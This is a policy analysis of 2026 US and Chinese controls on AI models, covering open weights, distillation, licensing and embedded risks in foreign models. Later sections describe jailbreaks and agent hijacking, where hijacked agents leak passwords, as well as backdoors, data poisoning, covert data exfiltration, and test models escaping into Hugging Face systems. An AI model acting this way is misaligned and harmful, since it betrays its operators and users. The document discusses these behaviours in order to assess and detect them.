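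### Controlling a service and controlling a file

Washington's order stopped people from using a service, while Beijing's draft covers only the transfer of the model itself. A European bank that rents an American model can therefore lose access overnight, but an American company running Chinese weights on its own machines would not be affected until it wanted the next version.

Beijing can leave services out of the catalog because the Chinese government still has power over providers inside China. Officials could order them to block foreign users at any time, as American officials in effect did with Anthropic. Nobody can recall published weights, so a government that wants to control them has to act before release, which is when the draft's registration and licensing rules apply.

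The United States had tried to control weights earlier, in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days in office. The rule mainly limited exports of AI chips, but it also required licenses to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. It covered weights that foreign developers had trained on American-designed chips as well (Caixin Global, 2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

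The diffusion rule exempted models with published weights because officials judged that their economic and social benefits outweighed the threat. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, since anyone could download a better model. China's draft uses the same compute figure, 10²⁶ operations, and exempts technology that is already public. Its main addition is a license requirement for publishing, which the American rule did not restrict. This matters more for China, whose leading companies publish their weights, than it would have for the United States, where most of the top models are closed.

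American officials may also be moving toward controlling models before release, without a written rule. On June 2, ten days before the order, Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government on releasing frontier models. On June 26, another American developer announced that it had shown the government its next models and, at the government's request, would give them first to a small group of trusted partners. It expected a wider release in the following weeks. Foreign customers kept their existing access but had to wait for the new models while selected users got them. A delay of a few weeks would matter mainly in cyber defense.

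### Compared with mineral restrictions

The next table compares the two AI measures with China's mineral licensing.

| | Mineral licensing | American order, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | New shipments | All foreign use of two models | Transfer of restricted models abroad |
| Time until users feel it | Weeks | Hours | Until they want a newer version |
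| Warning | None to about four weeks | None for customers | A month for comments, but registration from day one |
| Exceptions | Individual approvals | From June 26, listed American organizations and their staff (Mythos only) | Services, public technology, automatic licenses for open releases |
| What users have the next day | A few weeks of stock | Other models | Everything they have downloaded |

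Access to an AI model can be cut off and restored at greater **speed** than a supply of minerals. A car plant's stock of magnets delays the effect of a restriction, but the plant also has to wait for new magnets after the restriction ends. Anthropic's customers lost access within hours, and Anthropic could restore it about as quickly. A sudden model cutoff can therefore do less total damage than a mineral shortage if it is short. A cutoff does the most harm to work that cannot pause, such as monitoring a network for intruders.

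The Chinese draft gives developers more warning than the American restriction on Fable did. Developers can read the draft, measure their models against its thresholds and send objections to the ministry. Nobody outside the American government could have known that Fable would be restricted, because there was no published threshold for it to exceed. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could still publish technical limits for models of concern, so that all developers know what would trigger government action. Importers could then also see which models are most likely to be restricted and avoid depending on them.

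It has been easier to restrict particular buyers' access to minerals than to AI models, because Chinese officials license minerals buyer by buyer. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans in an evening, so the order affected everyone. This difficulty probably protects foreign users only temporarily, because a provider can ask customers for proof of nationality or address in advance. The June 26 list was already quite selective, down to the foreign staff of particular organizations. China's commerce ministry also promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed in 2025.

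**The effect on users** depends on how good the alternatives are. The June order named only two models, so customers could switch to Anthropic's older models or to a competitor's. For most tasks that would have been an inconvenience, but the gap was larger in cybersecurity. In a July assessment by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, models attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model, completed 17 steps on average, while the leading American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. But the testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have gotten that performance.

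Mineral restrictions are also easier to deny than a model shutdown, because a government can blame a late shipment on slow paperwork, while everyone notices when a model stops working. A government that wanted to pressure an importer quietly would probably delay the importer's access to new models or limit how much it may use them, rather than shut them off.

### Does lost revenue discourage a cutoff?

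The main reason to expect few cutoffs is that they cost the supplier's country money. China's rare earth exports earn so little that withholding them costs it almost nothing. Foreign sales of leading American AI models are almost certainly worth many times as much. Customers abroad who stop trusting American models can switch to Chinese ones, and Washington wants the rest of the world to use American technology. On this view, an American government would not cut off the world's access to the country's best AI products.

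Lutnick restricted Fable in June despite the prospect of lost revenue. His order came the same week Anthropic released Fable, when the company most needed to win customers.

Concern about lost sales may have shortened the shutdown. Rozenshtein wrote on June 15 that both Anthropic and the government had signaled they wanted to settle quickly, the government because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Access was restored 16 days later. The timing doesn't prove that revenue was the reason, since Lutnick's second letter cited improved safeguards. But a government that doesn't mind its suppliers losing sales has little reason to hurry, and China has kept dysprosium from Japan for months.

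The argument also assumes that the government bears the loss. In June, nearly all of it fell on Anthropic, a company the administration disliked. Since the government reportedly planned no similar restrictions on other models, Anthropic's customers could turn to its American competitors, and the country lost much less than Anthropic did. A ban on all American models would cost the country far more and is correspondingly less likely. A bank that can switch between two American providers has some protection against an order aimed at one of them, but not against an order aimed at the bank's country.

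The order in which users regained access is also evidence against the argument. American infrastructure operators were first, and foreign companies, which were also paying customers, had to wait until July. If revenue had been the priority, there would have been no reason to put foreign companies last.

In China's case, the revenue argument applies mainly to selling access to models as a service abroad, which the draft catalog does not cover. Open weights bring in no direct payment, although they attract developers who may later buy services. Beijing would therefore lose less immediate revenue by holding back new open weights than Washington would by shutting off American services, and companies that run Chinese models on their own machines can't rely on their value as customers to protect them from a cutoff.

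## What changes when the product can be copied

A new Chinese export restriction would barely affect an American company that runs Chinese model weights on its own machines until the company wanted a newer model. Car plants, by contrast, ran short of Chinese magnets within weeks of export restrictions. Much of the difference comes from whether one use of the product prevents another. A gram of dysprosium in one motor can't be used in another until someone scraps the first. Economists call such a product rival. Weights are non-rival because a thousand companies can run the same model at once without leaving less of it for anyone else, and use doesn't wear out the file.

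### One file, any number of users

Copying a model costs almost nothing. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reports that the weights of Kimi K3, Moonshot's largest model, take up 1.56 terabytes. They fit on an ordinary two-terabyte drive and take about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit connection. On the day Moonshot published the weights, the marketplace OpenRouter offered K3 from seven providers, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

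A developer controls the only copies of a model until it publishes the weights, after which anyone who has the file can pass it on. Beijing could order Moonshot to take down its files, and Hugging Face could remove its copy, but neither could delete what other people had already downloaded. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open weights "come with no undo button". Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* describes the spread of Chinese models as "far harder to contain than physical supply chains". Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face over the year to mid-2026.

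Published weights protect an importer because the supplier can't take them back, but this also worries governments because attackers can keep them too. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk" of misuse.

A supplier's government can still withhold anything that nobody abroad has copied yet, including the next version of an open model and every version of a closed one. An importer can't stockpile the American models it uses through an API because it never receives the model files, so it can only stockpile substitutes.

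### What a stockpile of weights protects

Suppose a country holds 100 tonnes of dysprosium and its factories use 20 tonnes a month. If imports stop, the reserve lasts five months.

If the country also stores a copy of Kimi K3, that reserve never runs out, however many offices use it, but it does become outdated. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. A copy stored on the day of a cutoff would start about four months behind and fall another month behind every month.

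The stored model also becomes expensive to run compared with newer models that do the same work. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected current and past prices for running AI benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and found that the price of reaching a given score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. The next table applies both trends to the two reserves, assuming a starting lag of four months.

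| Months after the cutoff | Dysprosium left | Stored model's lag behind the best closed models | Cost of the same work on the newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 tonnes | 4 months | 100% |
| 3 | 40 tonnes | 7 months | 56–67% |
| 5 | none | 9 months | 38–51% |
| 12 | none | 16 months | 10–20% |
| 24 | none | 28 months | 1–4% |

After two years, a company limited to the stored copy could be paying at least 25 times as much as a foreign competitor for the same answers. This probably overstates the damage, because part of the fall in price comes from cheaper chips, which would also make the stored model cheaper to run if the country could still buy them. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) gives a similar rate of price decline, five- to tenfold a year, but warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small, cheap models, which seem more brittle in other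 uses.

The starting lag is also uncertain, and four months may be too short. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, partly on tests that no developer had seen. It put the model about eight months behind the American frontier, although DeepSeek's own results implied about two. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and suggests a possible reason, which is that public tests understate the gap by almost half. Correcting for that would raise the four-month estimate to nearly eight.

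In cybersecurity, where a small gap matters most, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that open-weight models lag the frontier by six to seven months as of October 2026. AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from an earlier six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

A country has to buy more dysprosium to refill its reserve, but it can update a reserve of model weights by downloading each new release. The weights reserve can stay nearly current as long as open releases continue, so it is mainly useful if they stop or if a government blocks the site that distributes them. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend planning for both by keeping lawfully obtained weights and the capacity to run them, instead of relying on continued access to a website. A stored copy would still contain any hidden fault from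 its training.

### Running the stored copy

To use the file, a country needs enough chips to hold the whole model in fast memory. Moonshot trained K3 to work with weights rounded to four bits, or half a byte, so the download for its 2.8 trillion weights is 1.56 terabytes. Nine chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each could hold that, with about 170 gigabytes left over for the conversations in progress. At one byte per weight, the model would fill 2.8 terabytes and need at least 15 of those chips.

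However, nine is only the minimum for loading the model, and Moonshot recommends 64 or more, partly because of K3's design. According to Moonshot AI's documentation page, *Kimi K3*, the model has 896 groups of weights called experts and sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to only 16 of them. Each token uses about 104 billion weights, less than 4 percent of the total, but the rest have to be ready in memory in case the next token needs them. A single user would leave most of that hardware idle, while a host with thousands of users can keep it busy, so sharing a big model is much cheaper than running one for oneself.

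An analyst quoted in Ji and Pedone's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* says running K3 well takes Nvidia racks that cost $4 million to $6 million each. At Moonshot's price of $15 per million output tokens, $5 million would buy about 330 billion tokens from someone else's machines. A ministry that wanted K3 only for emergencies would take a very long time to use that many.

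The hardware also needs power. Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for big clusters work out at 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts per chip, so 64 chips would draw roughly 100 kilowatts. Running continuously, they would use about as much electricity as 80 American homes. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a modest national capacity for running open or licensed models at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and stress that it won't work without people who can test, adapt and operate the models. Downloading a model doesn't supply these people, and a country that has always rented its AI may have few of them.

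A reserve of model weights has one practical advantage over a stockpile of metal, because the chips needed to run the model don't have to sit idle until an emergency. They can do ordinary work for a hospital or university and switch to the stored model when a foreign service fails, as long as someone has rehearsed the switch.

### Updates, security fixes and license terms

A model's weights don't change after a download, but the software around them does. The programs that load the model and pass requests to it have security flaws, and new attacks on the model itself keep appearing. Developers usually respond to those attacks by releasing new weights. If the releases stop, users have to find and fix the model's weaknesses themselves.

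Attackers can also use a newer model than the one in the reserve. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported an experiment on the Firefox web browser. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, so anyone who understands the code can work out which flaw it repairs. The open-weight model GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did this for six Firefox releases and built working attacks that required only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each. Until then, users had some time to update while a skilled person wrote such an attack. A country that freezes its defensive tools during a cutoff also loses some of that time.

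Labs may also stop releasing new versions for commercial reasons. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that the Chinese open-weight labs will be the first to have trouble raising money, and that their models will start to fall behind three to nine months later. Moonshot raised $2 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of more than $20 billion, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026), but its yearly revenue was only a little over $200 million. If a lab fails, everyone can keep using the weights it has published, but there may be nobody to pay for new ones, whereas a bankrupt mine still has ore that its next owner can extract.

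License terms can also tighten from one version to the next. Moonshot's license for K2, released in July 2025, required very little. A company whose product had more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display the name "Kimi K2". Under the K3 license, a company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. That covers every large cloud company. An American startup that rents K3 from an American host may therefore depend on a contract between that host and a company in Beijing.

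License terms restrain lawful commercial users more than anyone else, and an importer's economy depends on those users. Özcan and colleagues note that Chinese researchers allegedly used Meta's open models for military purposes that Meta's license forbids. Meta could do little about it, whereas a company listed in New York is easier to sue.

### Chips are the closer match to minerals

Governments' experience with minerals applies better to AI chips than to models. When one company is using a chip's capacity, others can't use it. Nobody can copy a chip, so a country that can't make advanced chips has to import each one, and customs officers can stop them at the border. Supply is also concentrated, with TSMC in Taiwan manufacturing most advanced chips.

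The main difference is that factories use up dysprosium by building it into products, while a chip stays useful for years. A country cut off from new chips can keep running the ones it has. If 5 percent of them failed each year (an illustrative figure), a data center that started with 1,000 would still have about 770 after five years. A chip embargo therefore mostly stops an importer from adding computing capacity, and the harm builds slowly.

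A reserve of chips loses its usefulness faster than the chips' failure rate suggests, because everyone else keeps buying. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. A reserve equal to 1 percent of a quarter's sales would equal only 0.4 percent of the same quarter's sales a year later. Gundlach and colleagues also find that running the newest models is getting 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models are bigger and reason at greater length. A fixed stock of chips can therefore do less of the newest work each year, even as it does more of the older work.

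Chip restrictions, like mineral restrictions, give buyers a reason to find substitutes. The United States tightened its controls on sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. In June 2026, the Chinese delivery company Meituan launched a 1.6-trillion-weight model that it said it had trained entirely on Chinese-made chips (Fortune, 2026). That took less than four years, less time than Japan needed to reduce its reliance on Chinese rare earths. According to Just Security's essay, though, the American controls on chipmaking equipment have caused real costs and delays. The machines that print circuits on chips are harder to replace than the chips themselves, much as refineries are harder to replace than ore.

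### Copying a model through its answers

Keeping the weights secret doesn't entirely prevent copying, because developers can train their own models on a closed model's answers. In this technique, called distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, often chosen to cover skills its own model lacks. It records the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them, discards the bad ones, and trains its own model to produce answers like the rest. The resulting weights are different, but the abilities can be quite similar. Most labs use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but using it on a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

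In June 2026, Anthropic told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with its Claude models in six weeks, through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). A rough estimate shows why this would be attractive. If each answer ran to 1,000 tokens, the operators would have collected about 29 billion tokens, which would cost about $1.4 million even at $50 per million tokens, the price of Anthropic's expensive Fable model. Woodward and Rogoyski put the training program for one frontier model at hundreds of millions. The two sums aren't directly comparable, because a distiller still has to train a capable model of its own first.

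In September, the American National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies say the companies gained access through ordinary API accounts, cloud providers, resellers that strip out information about the user, and unofficial proxies known as "transfer stations". They call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy.

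That last claim matters most to importers, who would be counting on Chinese models after an American cutoff. The published evidence doesn't settle it:

- The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable to train K3. But because of the June shutdown, Fable was on sale for about three weeks at most before Moonshot announced K3 on July 16, so its answers can only have influenced the last stage of training. The agencies also list older Claude models, which Moonshot could have used for longer.
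- Their dates for DeepSeek don't all fit. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Epoch AI's records show that the first came out in August 2025 and the second in September. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, but it can't have used them for the original R1.
- The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. This seems fair, though DeepSeek's figure was for the training run and was never the full cost of the model.

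The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to Associated Press (2026), and Alibaba had not immediately responded to Reuters in June. The Chinese government has responded instead. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), issued in July after the first accusations about K3, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce says that there is no evidence for the charges, that the gap between American and Chinese releases is extremely short, and that many American companies distill Chinese models. After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation common practice and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used it as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies.

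The ministry is right that copying goes both ways. Fortune reports that the American lab Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, and that the coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent. But Moonshot publishes its weights for others to build on, whereas American companies forbid competitors to train on their models' answers. This difference weakens the charge of a double standard, at least where fraudulent accounts were involved.

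American companies disagree about how to respond to distillation. According to Caixin's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive published a letter in July with Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, asking policymakers to address unlawful extraction through targeted legal and commercial measures and to leave distillation itself alone. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin that American companies lobby instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. Osmonbekov (2026) notes that American export controls don't cover it either.

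A carmaker that buys Chinese magnets doesn't acquire any of China's refining ability, so Beijing has no reason to treat an ordinary sale as a leak, whereas an American developer selling access to its model does. Even a government with no wish to pressure its allies might therefore want stricter identity checks, lower usage limits and fewer resellers for foreign customers. The three agencies also advise developers to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. An honest company that sends heavy traffic through a reseller could look much like a distiller, and might receive worse answers without finding out.

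### The encryption precedent

The United States has tried before to restrict exports of something easy to copy. For much of the 1990s it classified strong encryption software as a munition, to keep secure communications from foreign adversaries. Companies could generally sell only weakened versions abroad, often with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher took eight days to find the one protecting a message sent with the export version of the Netscape browser.

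Strong encryption spread abroad despite US export controls. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon reached other countries over the internet. Because the controls didn't cover printed books, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Supporters later took printed code for a newer version out of the country, scanned it and rebuilt the program. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute the controls' failure to academic publication, open-source software and pressure from industry. The government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000.

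Encryption export rules are a good precedent for published weights, because a license requirement does little to restrict a file that anyone can download. The revised encryption rules of 2000 let people export publicly available source code after notifying the government, and the diffusion rule and China's draft catalog made similar exceptions for what was already public.

The encryption precedent is a poor guide to the rest of the AI market, partly because good encryption stays useful for decades. The American government adopted the AES cipher in 2001, and banks still rely on it. A foreigner who had obtained a strong cipher needed nothing more from the supplier, so withholding later versions would have achieved little. But an AI importer denied the next model would fall further behind every month.

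Encryption also took few resources to develop and run. Two Belgian cryptographers designed the cipher that became AES, which shows how little the rest of the world depended on American skill, and an ordinary home computer could run it. By contrast, very few organizations could train a replacement for Fable or K3, and running even a free copy of K3 takes a rack of scarce chips.

Finally, the encryption controls covered software that customers had to have on their own machines, so once an American company had sold one copy abroad, the buyer could make more. Anthropic never sent Fable's weights to its customers, which is why the order of June 2026 could take effect within hours. If the American software companies of the 1990s had kept their encryption programs on their own servers and sold only access, Washington could have cut off foreign customers just as quickly, though few customers would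 have trusted an American server with their secrets.

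## Behaviors built into a foreign model

A company that downloads a foreign model takes on whatever tendencies the model acquired in training, including some that the developer may not know about. Programmers could check what PGP did by reading its source code, which MIT Press published as a book, but reading the 2.8 trillion numbers that make up Kimi K3 doesn't show how it will answer a given question.

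### What local hosting fixes

Early American warnings about the Chinese company DeepSeek often combined two problems that have different remedies. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) accused DeepSeek's app of sending data to China and its model of covertly censoring answers under Chinese law. According to the Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek*, the company's privacy policy says that user data goes to servers in China unless the user downloads the model and runs it locally. An American company that runs DeepSeek's model on its own servers avoids this exposure but still gets any censorship trained into the weights.

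| | What can go wrong | Does running the weights locally remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data exposure | Prompts and documents reach the provider, and perhaps its government | Yes |
| Political slant or censorship | The model refuses some subjects, or answers falsely or one-sidedly | No |
| Weaker safeguards | The model obeys malicious users, or malicious text in a document | No, but the operator can add filters |
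| Insecure code | Software that the model writes has exploitable flaws | No |
| Backdoor | The model misbehaves only when a particular trigger is present | No |

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that censorship by a filter in the provider's software affects only the provider's own service, while censorship built into the weights is present in every copy of the model.

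### Political slant and censorship

Political slant is fairly easy to test for, so there is a lot of evidence on it. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested nine models on 145 questions about Chinese politics, asking each model every question 100 times. When the questions were in Chinese, the Chinese models BaiChuan, DeepSeek, Ernie Bot and ChatGLM refused 60 percent, about 36 percent, 32 percent and 10 percent of them, respectively. The five American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent. Some answers were false. For example, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

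Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and to keep out content that could undermine the state. The refusals are consistent with those rules. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on less sensitive topics, and ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before the rules took effect. But Pan and Xu caution that their comparison can't prove regulation caused the difference.

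Liu and colleagues used a tighter design, keeping each request the same and changing only whether it concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the version about China. They also refused requests to help organize people more often than requests for help with political opinions, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research found the same priority among China's internet censors, who tolerate much criticism but suppress anything that might bring crowds together.

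Counting refusals can entirely miss a slant in a model's answers. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, a 2026 paper on political censorship in models, reports a human review of 128 answers in Chinese from four models. Qwen didn't refuse the questions, but 94 percent of its answers used the Communist Party's framing, as did 78 percent of DeepSeek's. Another Chinese model, GLM-Z1, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 questions in English but refused the ones about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong in Chinese.

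CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. Its tests also show large differences between languages. In a later evaluation, in late 2025, answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of the Party's talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English. Kimi was about as censored in Chinese as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A company that uses such a model to sort English complaints may never notice the censorship, but a Taiwanese publisher or a school teaching Chinese history would have much more reason to worry.

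### American models have slants too

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models from several regions to describe 3,991 political figures. In a separate conversation, they asked each model how favorable its own description was. Chinese and Western models differed, but American models also differed from one another, particularly on progressive values, with Google's Gemini close to the progressive end. Buyl and colleagues don't treat any model as neutral. Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political tests to 24 conversational models, and most scored left of center. He also moved a model along the political spectrum by training it further on a modest amount of partisan text.

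A model's slant can also come from a country other than its developer's. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) cites research that found Chinese state-coordinated media in multilingual training data. Further training on that material made models more favorable to the Chinese government. An American model trained on Chinese web text may therefore pick up some of the same slant without instruction from Beijing.

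A refusal may also come from something other than censorship. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested how 19 models handled 50 well-founded claims critical of China, such as that the military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. Ten models treated these claims much like other political content. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied with 83 percent of the requests about China but only 70 percent of comparable harmless ones, so its refusals came from general caution about politics. *InfoOps Bench* attributes the low scores of two Chinese labs partly to censorship. Liu and colleagues similarly found that the overall gap in political refusals between Chinese and American models depended on which models they compared.

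### Weaker safeguards

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and to ignore instructions from people other than the user. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around the refusals. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads while doing a task for someone else. A jailbreak usually harms a third party, whereas hijacking harms the company that uses the model.

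In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found DeepSeek's models vulnerable to both jailbreaks and agent hijacking. With a common jailbreak, the most secure of them complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow an attacker's instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on users' passwords. CAISI has some interest in such findings, since it belongs to the US Commerce Department, whose secretary used the results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But the gaps are too large to be explained by a slightly unfavorable choice of tests.

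They also narrowed within a year, at least for one Chinese developer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks CAISI tried on the model succeeded. CAISI's new attacks took more attempts to work than on other open-weight models, though fewer than on closed American ones. GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused when testers had it build an attack step by step, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking tasks either.

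Part of the difference comes from how companies supply the models. In its safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American closed models with the separate filters that their providers put around them, whereas people who download weights have to add their own. Anyone holding the weights can also remove the model's own safeguards, whether the model comes from a Chinese or an American company. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee put the cost of doing so for Z.ai's newest model at a few thousand dollars. The committees also point to South Korea, where a hacker broke into several large banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026, reportedly using a tool that ran on a DeepSeek model and could have been used against a bank that had never used Chinese AI.

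Some risky tendencies are neither political nor malicious. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Moonshot itself warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when its instructions are ambiguous. American models can also go further than their operators want. In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models with reduced safeguards in an environment it thought was isolated, and they got into Hugging Face's production systems. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who set up the test, because the models were pursuing the goal they had been given and no limits were enforced.

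### Insecure code

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike reports a stranger kind of embedded behavior. Its researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks, adding irrelevant details about the customer, such as its industry or location. They tried 121 combinations of details and ran every task five times with each, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. They ran the raw weights, so filters in DeepSeek's app or API could not affect the results.

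Without the added details, 19 percent of R1's answers contained security flaws, close to the 16 percent Lawfare reports for a Western open model in the same tests. When the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate of severe flaws rose to 27.2 percent. Mentions of Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also made the code less secure. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, sometimes after planning the whole answer in its reasoning.

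The Tibet result is weak on its own. Each combination produced 250 answers, so the rise from 19 to 27.2 percent amounts to about 20 extra flawed programs. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, chance alone would probably produce a rise that large in one or two of 121 combinations. The scores also came from an AI judge, which identified vulnerable programs correctly 91 percent of the time when a person checked 85 of them. The pattern across subjects is harder to dismiss because the ones with significant effects are those that Chinese censors treat as sensitive.

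CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train its model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line also taught it to associate certain names with something bad, and that this association affected its work on unrelated tasks. Researchers call such side effects emergent misalignment. If CrowdStrike is right, a developer could pass on a security fault that it did not intend and had no reason to look for. A buyer who considers only whether the supplier is hostile would miss such a fault.

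### Backdoors

A backdoor is a behavior built into a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. *Sleeper Agents*, published by Anthropic researchers in 2024, showed that a model could behave well until its trigger appeared. According to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), the trigger could be as ordinary as the current year in the model's standing instructions. A range of safety training methods failed to remove the behavior. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a specialized method has since done better, even without knowledge of the trigger, though only in the models researchers tested.

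An outsider can also put a backdoor in a model by planting text on the public web, which developers use for training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and added a few poisoned documents to the training text. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish when they met a trigger phrase, while 100 were too few. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

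Before this study, researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make larger models harder to poison. But Souly and colleagues tested a harmless behavior, and Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many weights as their largest model. A second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, slowly weakened with further training on clean text. Whether 250 documents could plant a harmful behavior in a frontier model remains unknown. The result does show that a model from a friendly country could carry a backdoor its developer never intended, because American developers also train on the public web.

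A backdoor can also expose a company's data even if the company hosts the model itself. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a laboratory agent, built on open weights, that secretly sends data out when its trigger is present while giving the user the same visible answer as before. Blocking unapproved outgoing connections would give the company some protection.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly shown a deliberate backdoor in a widely used foreign model. CrowdStrike's result is probably the closest, and CrowdStrike doubts that anyone intended it. Developers also have a reason not to plant one, because they can't take back published weights. Better detection methods could find a backdoor five years after release, and its discovery could ruin the developer's foreign business.

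### What a clean scan proves

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the best-known scanner for backdoors. The paper reports that a poisoned model tends to memorize the examples used to poison it unusually well. The scanner gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data, picks out suspicious phrases, and checks whether any of them changes the model's behavior in ways typical of a backdoor. For example, the model may focus on the phrase, ignore the rest of the prompt and give nearly the same answer every time. The scanner works even when the trigger and the harmful behavior are unknown.

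*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that Microsoft's scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner also worked out a usable trigger for most of six models that researchers had trained to write insecure code, a harder case because the output varies. The tests covered models of up to 14 billion weights, and Microsoft says the scanner may miss some kinds of backdoor. The scanner needs the model's file, so an American firm can scan the Chinese weights it runs, but a European bank can't scan the American model it rents.

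Other methods have partly succeeded in detecting hidden behaviors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a model whose backdoor is triggered by a deployment marker. The method found phrases about being deployed, but none of them triggered the backdoor. Such phrases would give an investigator a good lead but not proof. Probes that read a model's internal activity have also detected, with very few mistakes, when laboratory sleeper agents were about to misbehave. They could help a company monitor its model in use.
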